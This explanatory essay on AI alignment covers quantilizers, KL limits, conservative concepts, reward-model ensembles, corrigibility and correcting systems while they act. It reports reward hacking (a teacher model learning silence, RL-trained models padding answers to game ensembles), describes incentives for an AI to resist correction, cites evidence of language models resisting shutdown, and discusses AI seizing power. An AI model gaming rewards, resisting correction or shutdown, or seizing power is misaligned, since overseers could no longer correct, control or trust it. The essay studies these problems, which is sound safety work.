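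With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward program scored each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum. The teacher used most of the 20 nats in the first few turns, because once a conversation is silent, Mixtral itself predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89 per cent of comparisons.

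Even an allowance of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that happens only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore their students even that often. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can exploit simple patterns to which an imitator gives too much probability. It doesn't show a capable agent waiting for a new event before maximising the proxy, and the silent teacher did no serious harm.

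Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and action B probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

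If the true model of human behaviour is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays within a given KL limit of this imitator also stays within that limit of real people. The system should need help less often as it learns, but people have to remain available. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting by comparing the predictions of several trained networks, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

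### Lost performance and the choice of a limit

Holding a system close to human behaviour also limits how much better than people it can become. If a researcher had a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have at most a one-in-10-million chance. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation, and claim only that their approach could lead to systems that avoid catastrophe and perform somewhat better than people. Taylor suggested making a system's impact low only in the areas where that matters, so it could optimise harder elsewhere.

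Somebody also has to choose the limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimising a proxy begins to do harm, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Marklund and colleagues prove that some intermediate pressure can help, but their proof does not identify that pressure. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives a safe range in principle, but only if r is accurate for the situations in which the system will act.

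Maier and colleagues add that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because networks, data and computing power are all limited. This applies to penalties as well as rewards. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed KL penalty, but once the teacher found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty stronger, the teacher learned nothing, so they had to build the limit into the network's design instead.

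How to train a quantilizer is likewise an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. But developers can approximate one without further training. *Explained simply quantilizers* mentions sampling several actions from a model and choosing at random among the best. Ordinary best-of-n selection gives any answer at most n times as often as the model does, so it has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

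### Where a safe base distribution would come from

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution. If people would cause a disaster once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause a disaster once in 100 tries. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution, and that it works badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results.

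*When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to mention some failures in an objective, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. This makes human behaviour a sensible base distribution for a quantilizer. A surgeon writing an objective might forget to mention consent because surgeons almost never operate without it, and a quantilizer handles that sort of omission well. The argument is weaker for harms that people routinely cause without noticing, since these could be missing from the objective and still common in the base distribution.

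It also stops working when an AI system acts in situations no person has faced. A robot with abilities that people lack, or a system that makes thousands of decisions a second, has no record of human behaviour to imitate.

If people know more about the possible harms, they can do better than a quantilizer. Taylor's optimality result assumes that they know only the base distribution's average harm. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends the method for cases where it's easy to specify a safe policy but hard to specify much about the harm. If people can specify what must not happen, a rule against it may reduce performance less than a quantilizer would.

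### Many choices in a row

A small risk on each decision adds up to a large one over many decisions. In the example with a single harmful action, the quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking that action each time it chooses. Over 10,000 such choices, it has a 63 per cent chance of picking the harmful action at least once.

Applying the rule separately to each step weakens its protection. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each step up to 100 times more likely than it would be for a person, so a particular sequence of ten steps could become up to 100¹⁰ times more likely. Each step would be something people ordinarily do, but the whole plan might be one that nobody would ever carry out. Applying the rule once to complete plans avoids this, because any sequence can then become at most 100 times more likely. Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about KL penalties, and advise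 developers to track the total KL divergence for a conversation rather than the average per word.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that choosing among complete plans can be practical, even though the number of plans grows enormously with their length. The post extends quantilizers to Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model in which the result of an action depends only on the current state, and gives an algorithm that finds the right policy in reasonable computing time. However, it assumes that the harm from each choice is independent of the other choices. A system that bought several harmless chemicals, one at a time, and then mixed them into a poison would break that assumption.

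### Successors that are not mild

A quantilizer's proxy does not penalise building a hard maximiser. A plan to write a powerful optimiser and leave everything to it might score very highly, as it would for a satisficer. MIRI replies that the base distribution can prevent this, because if people would almost never hand a decision to a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

How reassuring this is depends on whom the system imitates. Engineers often write and run optimisation programs, so a system that imitates them would have many such actions in its base distribution. If one engineering plan in 1,000 involved starting a powerful optimiser with a flawed goal, and those plans all scored in the top 1 per cent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose one 10 per cent of the time. A system that imitates nurses would have far fewer such plans to choose from.

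*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as part of a more general problem called *robust delegation*. An agent that creates a more intelligent successor controls the successor's design, but the successor has the advantage afterwards. The agent would need to pass on its own limits as well as its goals, and a quantilizer has no goal of staying mild to pass on.

An agent may even accidentally create something that optimises harder than it does. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search through a rich enough set of possibilities may turn up something that is itself an optimiser with a different goal. Ranking plans by score is a search of this kind. If a high-scoring plan contained a program that nobody recognised as an optimiser, the quantilizer would treat that plan like any other. The limit of 1/q would restrict how often it chose the plan, but not what the program did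 afterwards.

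## Learning concepts that fail less sharply

A mild optimiser doesn't correct the errors in its objective but tries to avoid them. Other methods try to remove the errors, or to keep a system away from cases it models poorly. To stop a hard maximiser from exploiting the errors, a method has to lower the uniform error, not only the average error, or at least ensure that no bad state gets a top score.

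### Drawing a tight boundary around known examples

A *conservative concept* is a learned category drawn tightly around known examples, so that doubtful cases fall outside it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may also accept an extremely tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to produce. But if the rule accepted only the 10,000 examples, the system couldn't make anything, because it can't copy any of them perfectly. Arbital's *AI alignment*, which uses burritos as its example, proposes a compromise in which the boundary should be fairly simple and let in as few things as possible.

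Suppose a system runs a factory that can make screwdrivers in whole-centimetre lengths from 1 to 50, but only those from 6 to 40 centimetres are useful. People have shown the system examples between 10 and 30 centimetres long. Since shorter screwdrivers use less metal, the system makes the shortest one that fits its concept of a screwdriver.

| Lengths accepted (cm) | Useful lengths missed | Useless lengths accepted | What the system makes |
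|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 0 of 35 | 15 | 1 cm, useless |
| 4 to 45 | 0 of 35 | 7 | 4 cm, useless |
| 10 to 30 | 14 of 35 | 0 | 10 cm, useful |
| Only 15, 20 and 25 | 32 of 35 | 0 | 15 cm, useful |

The second concept makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the first, but the factory still produces something useless. The result improves only when the boundary excludes every length too short to be useful. However, the system then never produces a 6-centimetre screwdriver, which would have worked and used less metal.

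The boundary excludes more ordinary examples as the number of features grows. If it covers the middle 99 per cent of examples on each of 100 unrelated features, only about 37 per cent of ordinary screwdrivers fall within it on all 100.

How well a tight boundary works also depends on the representation the system draws it in. In the medical example with 10,000 features, a concept that accepts anything within 0.2 of a known good operation also accepts the same operation performed without consent. Checking each feature separately would exclude the operation without consent, because none of the known good operations lacks consent, but it would also make the system reject operations for many trivial reasons.

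Taylor and colleagues considered several ways to train conservative concepts and found problems with each. One is to train a second network to distinguish the system's products from real examples, and reward the system when that network can't tell them apart. But the second network may detect differences the system can't avoid, for example because it lacks the right shade of paint. Another is to compress the examples to their important features and match only those, but the compressing network may have adversarial examples of its own. They also thought it was unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept.

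### Asking about ambiguous cases

A system could ask a person about doubtful cases instead of rejecting them all. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an old parable in which the US Army trained a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. The network had learned to measure brightness. A better system would have detected that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on a cloudy day and asked a person about one.

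*KWIK learning*, short for "knows what it knows", does this with a list of hypotheses. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels it has received so far. If they all give the same answer for a new case, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it requests a label. In the tank example, "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness" give different answers for an American tank in bright sunshine, so the system requests a label.

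If people always answer correctly, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a list of N hypotheses leads to at most N − 1 questions. If the right hypothesis is on the list, the system also never makes a mistake when it decides alone, because it does so only when all the remaining hypotheses, including the right one, agree. This holds however unusual the case is, so a hard maximiser has no errors to exploit among the cases the system decides alone.

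The guarantee no longer holds if the right hypothesis is missing. A hospital system whose only hypotheses are "good operations cure the patient" and "good operations cure the patient cheaply" will never send a query about consent. A hard maximiser would then search for cases where all its hypotheses are wrong. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, researchers had efficient KWIK methods only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists or linear rules with few variables. One extension can handle some cases where no hypothesis is quite right, but the number of queries may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

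*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one in, say, 95 per cent of cases, without needing a correct hypothesis. A set with several answers shows that the case is ambiguous. The method limits only the average error rate, which Taylor and colleagues think isn't enough where a single error could be disastrous. It also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, which may stop being true once people react to the system, as the Soviets might by disguising their tanks.

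Taylor and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. The screwdriver factory would then make only objects that every remaining hypothesis classifies as screwdrivers, and could ask about the 6-centimetre one.

### Extending a concept to new situations

Staying close to known examples also rules out improvements that nobody has tried. *Concept extrapolation* is the attempt to carry a concept into situations where the model that defined it may break down. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, explored the problem with an imaginary AI surgeon. The AI has records of surgeons cutting out tumours with a scalpel, and each record has a score for how few cancer cells remained. The AI could copy the surgeons, use a laser that removes the tumour more effectively, or dissolve the patient in acid. The laser and the acid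 would both get a high score, but neither method appears in the records.

Armstrong's proposal starts with follow-up data on the patients. The AI looks for features that correlate with a high score, such as surviving the operation, living for years afterwards and thanking the surgeon. It then seeks a higher score while keeping these features roughly as they were, which allows laser surgery but rules out acid.

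Some of the features are things nobody wants. Patients who live longer pay more tax and are more likely to develop dementia, so the AI would try to preserve both. It might cause some pain if patients in the records complained about pain. If it preserves everything too strictly, it goes back to copying surgeons with scalpels.

So Armstrong would have people tell the AI which features it may ignore or reduce. The AI would then improve the desirable features only until they stopped correlating with the others. For instance, "not in pain" usually correlates with having a good life, but not if the patient is always drugged. The AI would begin with small changes and become less cautious as it received more feedback. Armstrong warned that it might still make its plans sound too attractive, even without intending to, because people tend to choose attractive descriptions.

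This method can greatly improve on the raw score by adding many things the score left out, but it doesn't bound the uniform error. If every patient in the records consented, consent doesn't vary with the score, so a search for features that correlate with success won't find it. A hard maximiser could preserve everything on the list and still sacrifice consent, just as the system in Neth's example sacrificed beauty.

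### Training on human judgements of similarity

Developers can also change the representation so that states people regard as different are no longer close together. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for pictures by fine-tuning networks to match people's odd-one-out judgements.

The same method could in principle use judgements about value. Suppose people compare three operations in the code with 100 features:

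- A, with consent
- B, the same as A but without consent
- C, with consent but different from A in 25 trivial ways

With equal weights, A and B are 0.1 apart and A and C are 0.5 apart, so the network picks C as the odd one out. People asked which operation differs most in acceptability pick B. If the other 99 features share the remaining weight equally, consent must have more than about 20 per cent of the total weight for the network to pick B too, compared with 1 per cent before. A single judgement can therefore change the distance a great deal, without anyone choosing the weight by hand.

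A better distance makes tests more informative. If neither U nor V changes by more than L per unit of distance, and a tested state t lies within distance r of a state x, then

error at x ≤ error at t + 2Lr

In the code with 10,000 features, consent forces L to be at least 80, so the error at a state could be up to 1.6 larger than at a tested state 0.01 away. That is more than the whole range of values. When consent has half the weight, an L of 1.13 is enough for that pair. If the same L worked everywhere, the error could be only about 0.11 larger than at a tested state 0.05 away. Testing a state near every possible state would then limit the uniform error, and therefore the harm a hard maximiser could do.

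The number of tests this requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method also assumes that U changes gently everywhere and therefore has no thin spikes. And people can correct only the distinctions that appear in their comparisons. If no example includes a patient whose relatives pressured them into agreeing, the network may still place such a patient next to one who agreed freely.

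### When two learners must share a concept

Wentworth wanted a way to check that a system's concepts match ours. He now pursues the *natural abstraction* programme with David Lorell to find out when such a match is guaranteed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that people, and even different networks, seem to arrive at many of the same concepts. Babies, for example, can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear the word. But there was no proof that different learners have to arrive at the same concepts.

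They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who each build a model of the same world. Each model includes *latent variables*, hidden quantities that explain what the learner observes. The theorem uses three conditions:

1. *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂.
2. *Mediation*: in each model, someone who knows the latent variable learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁.
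3. *Redundancy*: one can work out Alice's latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If all three hold, Bob's latent variable determines Alice's, whatever model Bob uses. Bob's variable must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share. This includes Alice's variable, because each set of observations reveals it.

Temperature is an example. Two well-separated parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either part. Given the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one part gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a *natural latent*.

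They also prove that, when the first two conditions hold, Alice has this guarantee only if her latent variable meets the third. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more from seeing it. Alice's guarantee then requires that one can work out her latent variable from X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so one must be able to work it out from X₂ too.

Facts about consent might fit the theorem quite well. If a signed form and a nurse's memory each reveal whether the patient agreed, any model that fully explains why the two match must contain that fact. It's much less clear that the theorem covers how bad it is to operate without consent. No theorem shows that any two sets of observations would each reveal V, and Wentworth argued earlier that values depend partly on situations that never occur. Natural latents also don't exist for every set of observations.

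The guarantee covers the information in Bob's model but not the distances, so the model could contain the fact of consent and still give it almost no weight. The theorem also doesn't cover which goal Bob pursues.

Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. This makes it far more useful, but their measure of error is an average. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips came up heads, then does the same again. If every bias is equally likely, the two majorities differ only about 2 per cent of the time, so the majority result is almost a natural latent. But nearly all the differences come from coins close to fair. If a system could choose the coin and had a reason to choose a fair one, the majorities would differ half the time.

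A hard maximiser can change which situations occur in much the same way. The theorem therefore doesn't lower either kind of error by itself. It could help researchers identify concepts they can reliably translate between a person and a machine, which would make an objective written in those concepts easier to check.

### Acting on the lowest score

Developers can also leave the concept uncertain and make the system cautious. They train a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*, and give the system a low score when the models disagree. This is a form of *pessimism*, scoring an option by how bad it might plausibly be.

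Pessimism requires less of a proxy than a small uniform error does. Suppose a cautious score P is never higher than V in any state. If a is the best state and b is the state with the highest P, then

V(b) ≥ P(b) ≥ P(a)

so the regret is at most V(a) − P(a). The score can be far too low almost everywhere without causing harm, as long as it isn't far too low for the best state. With an ensemble, the lowest score is safe in this sense if, for every option, at least one model doesn't overrate it.

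Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and five much smaller proxy models. To imitate disagreement among people, the researchers also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed. They compared the average of the five scores with two cautious rules, the lowest score and

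average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

In best-of-n selection, neither cautious rule led to any over-optimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. The plain average did when some labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered its performance.

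Two papers from 2026 extend the idea. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* uses the lowest score in a method that trains directly on preferences. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that choosing pessimistically can beat ordinary best-of-n in a simple model where quality is a weighted sum of features that follow bell curves.

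However, too much pessimism makes a system useless. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that if people assume nothing about the form of the true reward, the worst case for any unfamiliar action is unlimited. Every policy that might take even one such action then looks equally bad. A pessimistic system can compare new options only if people assume something that connects those options to familiar ones, such as that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If that assumption is wrong, the system's pessimistic score may be higher than the true reward.

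### When every model makes the same mistake

The next table shows three reward models scoring three answers. The penalised score uses λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True value | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

Between A and B, averaging the models' ratings selects B because one model badly overrates it, while both cautious rules select A. But all three models overrate C, so every rule selects C once it is available. The models' ratings of C are as close together as their ratings of A, so the spread in ratings doesn't reveal the error.

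Models that learn from the same data often share errors like this. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained five networks from scratch and made five reward models from each. All 25 did about equally well on ordinary test data. But two models from different networks disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

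This variety helped on a task of summarising online posts. A larger reward model preferred the summaries chosen by a single reward model to unoptimised ones 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five reward models that shared a pretrained network and 90 per cent for five that didn't. More caution was not always better, since taking the lowest score generally did worse than the other ways of combining scores.

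Eisenstein and colleagues then found five ways in which the trained language models got high scores from even the most varied ensembles without giving better answers. For example, about 8 per cent of the answers in the training data for a helpful assistant contained lists, but about half of the model's answers did after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When the aim was factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably left fewer chances for error.

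Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong way beyond their training data. This is the extremal Goodhart that Gao and colleagues blamed for over-optimisation of single reward models, and an ensemble doesn't prevent it. An ensemble would keep a system close to familiar cases if its models disagreed more on inputs further from their training data, as curves fitted to the same few points often do.

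The problem has persisted in later experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several models to judge answers to maths problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

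J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and nobody was optimising against the panel. With optimisation, those 51 questions are the kind of case a system would seek out.

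Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this correlation to the strength of the search. When a system picks the best of K candidates by the judges' average score, and the errors have light tails, the expected regret is at most

2 × √(2v log K)

where v measures the spread of the error in the average. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.5, doubling the number of judges again and again can reduce v to half its value for one judge, but no further. An unlimited panel choosing among 10,000 candidates then has the same limit as one judge choosing among 100.

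They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. In the table, the scores for C would be the same if C were worth 1.0. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a person who reads the answer or a program that checks it.

In one test, a small language model tried each of 120 maths problems 32 times, and at least one attempt was correct for 44 of them. Choosing attempts by the best single judge's score gave a correct answer for 9 problems, compared with 12 using the average of five judges' scores and 13 using the lowest of the five. Ensembles did slightly better than single judges overall, but the differences between ways of combining five judges were too small to mean much. Even the best method failed to pick a correct attempt for most of the 44 problems, although the language model was so weak that this result may not apply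 to better ones.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a limit on regret that uses two outside measures of quality with unrelated errors. For the maths problems, they used an exact check of the answer and a separate reward model. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. On open-ended questions, where no exact check exists, they compared two outside judges from different model families, whose scores were negatively correlated (−0.21).

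## Correcting the system while it acts

People can also correct an objective after a system has started to act on it. Most of the models so far assume that a system pursues one fixed objective to the end. If people notice an error early enough and change the objective, they limit the loss to what the error caused before the change.

### A race between correction and influence

Grace's doubts about fragility rested partly on the possibility that people could correct an AI system while it acts. She pictured AI gradually becoming a large part of how the world runs, while people kept modifying it, changing its role and building new systems. The outcome would depend on how fast people corrected its values compared with how fast its influence grew.

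Suppose that AI systems make 1 per cent of important decisions, and that their share doubles every year until it reaches 64 per cent after six years. Suppose also that the yearly harm equals that share multiplied by the average error in the systems' values. If people halve the error every year, the harm stays constant, but if they halve it only every three years, the harm after six years is 16 times its starting level.

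Grace pointed out that similar races are already under way. Companies and political processes often have goals that differ from broad human values, and laws and social pressure hold them back with mixed success. She found this alarming, but it wasn't obvious to her that slightly misaligned AI would be any worse. She considered this an empirical question about the size of different effects, and had seen little analysis of it.

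AI could also speed up correction. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith refers to a plan in which people control the motives and options of AI systems well enough to use the systems' labour, especially to make the next generation safe.

However, people usually correct only the errors they have seen. Each correction may lower the average error but leave a thin spike in the objective untouched, because nothing unusual happens until the system reaches it. If reaching the spike causes irreversible damage, correcting the error quickly afterwards won't help.

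### Asking before irreversible steps

Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, suggested a way around this in a comment on Grace's post. If an agent understood and respected people's desire for autonomy and control, it would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then change course even if AI became powerful very quickly.

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it doesn't resist when authorised people try to change its goal or switch it off. Turner thought Byrnes's comment deserved more attention. He argued that people keep steering the future through a corrigible agent, so its power becomes theirs. That argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis, because human values still shape the future even though nobody has written them down.

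The agent still needs some good concepts. A hospital system that represents operations with and without consent almost identically might not ask when it should. But it can be much less precise about when to ask than it would have to be about what people value, because asking too often wastes people's time, and only missing something serious could cause a disaster.

Researchers disagree about whether a capable agent would accept correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which defends MIRI's pessimism, argues that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody changes that goal. In Neth's example, a system that maximises happiness alone can reach 4.25 units of happiness, but only 3.32 if people add beauty to its objective. Accepting the correction would leave it 0.93 units worse off by its current objective. The system therefore has an incentive to resist correction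 when its objective is wrong, which is when people need to correct it.

A commenter on the post objected that pessimists treat difficulty in steering an AI system as proof that they were right, but don't change their minds when the difficulty turns out to have another cause and an easy fix.

Part of the problem may come from giving an agent two goals. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the alignment researcher Max Harms discussed earlier attempts to combine corrigibility with a useful goal, such as curing cancer. An agent with both goals has a reason to resist any correction that would get in the way of the cure. Harms proposes training an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible, which includes acting in careful, low-impact ways and reporting anything that might be going wrong.

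Another approach is to leave the agent unsure what people want, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as useful information. The weakness is that once an agent thinks it has learned enough, it has no further reason to defer to anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a joke about an AI that makes paperclips. People tell the AI that it cares more about the colour of things than about whether they are paperclips, so it should want to be shut down. The AI asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, then kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

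### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model of an incomplete proxy to let people step in at regular intervals. Each time, they look at the state of the world and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

If people know nothing about how the system will act, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might raise a counted feature slightly while destroying a huge amount of an uncounted one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up uncounted features only to gain more of the counted ones.

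People also need to know each feature's *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = gain in V per unit of the feature / extra resources needed per unit of the feature

A feature is highly sensitive if putting slightly more resources into it would do a lot of good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the proxy counts the most sensitive features, an efficient system that raises U with a small enough move also raises V. The sensitivities change as the system moves, so people have to keep updating the proxy.

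Suppose Neth's world is at (4, 2), with 4 units of happiness, 2 of beauty and all 20 units of resources in use. Putting slightly more resources into beauty would add four times as much value as putting the same amount into happiness, so people tell the system to maximise beauty. This helps until happiness and beauty are both at 3.32, and then it does harm. The table shows the state people would find at their first check, depending on how far the system had moved.

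| Distance moved before the check | Happiness | Beauty | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 2.48 | 6.33 |
| 1.5 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The guarantee therefore holds only if people check on the system often enough to keep up with how fast it changes the world. This is a small version of Grace's race. The system also must not hinder people when they try to change the proxy.

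Changing the proxy can even lead to the best possible state if the system keeps every uncounted feature exactly constant. In this version, people always make the proxy count the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one. The next table applies the method to the recommendation system from earlier, where the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. In this example, the system finishes optimising each proxy before people change it.

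| Round | Proxy counts | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 18.00 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | 5.24 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 5.24 | 19.49 |
| 2 | Quality, diversity | 5.24 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.97 |
| 3 | Revenue, quality | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |

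The proxy never includes more than two features at a time, yet V reaches its maximum of 20. With a fixed proxy that included only revenue and quality, V ended at 14.1.

Neth objects that people rarely have the measurements this requires. The first round already counts well-being, which the designers had left out because it was hard to measure. If people could measure every feature, they would have little need for a proxy. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring V, and people can't easily check that a system is holding features constant if they can't measure them. Finally, the proof relies on Compactness, which excludes any V with a lowest possible value.

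### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a weaker rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People give the system the best proxy they can think of and let it optimise. If things start getting worse overall, they stop it, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether V is rising or falling, not its exact level or which feature is responsible.

Suppose a system that maximises happiness starts at (3, 3), where V is 6. If people stop it as soon as V starts to fall, V ends up at about 6.58, close to the best possible value. If they notice only after beauty has dropped to 1, V is down to 5.17, and they would have been better off not running the system.

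Neth acknowledges that people may notice too late, because some harms are delayed and others affect things nobody can measure. Even when people see a decline, they may not know its cause. A natural disaster could make things worse while the system is helping, or other people could be working against it. The rule also doesn't guarantee any improvement, since V might start falling immediately. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule doesn't require anyone to notice a decline, but it does require a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward.

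Neth's rule works best when V falls gradually. In the railway example, V drops from 0.9 to 0 when the trains crash. The crash is the first sign of trouble, so stopping the system afterwards can only prevent further crashes.

The rule also assumes the system will let people switch it off. Neth cites work from 2025 that found some evidence of language models resisting shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this was role-play. He still thinks making systems accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.

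### Agents that don't search for the highest score

Turner questioned whether an AI system has to search for whatever scores highest under a model of value. In his view, people don't treat their own values this way. A person's values are many influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values sweets might reach for one when hungry, plan a trip to a shop, or salivate at the word. If one of these influences disappeared, the person would still value sweets.

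He compared two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about doing whatever the mother would judge to be hard work, while the other cares about working hard. The first child, if clever enough, will look for plans that fool the mother, so her judgement has to be right about every plan the child could think of. The second child has no reason to look for such plans, so the mother's judgement doesn't have to withstand that search.

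Turner thought that an agent that can reflect on its own thinking would also try not to fool itself. Suppose an AI values diamonds and considers simulating a superintelligence that might trick it into expecting a huge number of them. If the AI can predict that running the simulation would lead to fewer real diamonds, it will improve its production methods instead.

The optimiser's curse would still affect such an agent, but less severely if it compared fewer plans. If all the plans are equally good and the errors in estimating their value follow a bell curve, the best-looking of five is overestimated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9.

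But capable planning may bring the larger search back. Turner raised this objection himself, in the imagined voice of Nate Soares of MIRI. A smarter agent in effect considers more options. Turner's sketch of a planner considers five changes to a plan at a time and accepts the first improvement, repeating this until it can't find another. After 200,000 rounds, it would have considered a million changes and kept only those that its own evaluation favoured.

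Turner replied that an agent that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself. This preference helps only if the agent can foresee where its judgement will fail. A flaw that makes a bad plan look good may also make the agent confident that the plan is safe to consider.

Another critic argued that any AI system that does difficult work must choose its plans by strong selection, however it thinks, so a proposal for a safe system has to explain why this selection would favour good outcomes. A further objection was that nobody will give an agent exactly the right values, just as an evaluator is never perfect. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. He thought an AI with Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after ideal reflection.

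Turner's argument weakens the claim that an agent's values must withstand unlimited search. But a reflective agent protects its own values, and these may differ from V. If it never learned to care about consent, it would have no reason to see a plan that ignores consent as a mistake. Turner accepted that an agent that valued paperclips would systematically choose plans bad for people, but considered this a different problem from an agent exploiting errors in an evaluation.

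### Fragility, reflection and seizing power

An AI system with a reason to seize power also has a reason to prevent correction. Carlsmith separates the fragility claim from this one, which people often treat as part of it, and from a claim about reflection.

The claim about reflection is that people or AI systems that start with slightly different attitudes will still disagree after thinking everything through. This could be true even if value isn't fragile, because they might disagree and still be quite happy in one another's ideal worlds. Value could also be fragile even if they always reached the same conclusions, because any small difference would have been disastrous under extreme optimisation had it remained. Carlsmith notes that if both claims are true, one person's ideal future would usually be close to worthless to another.

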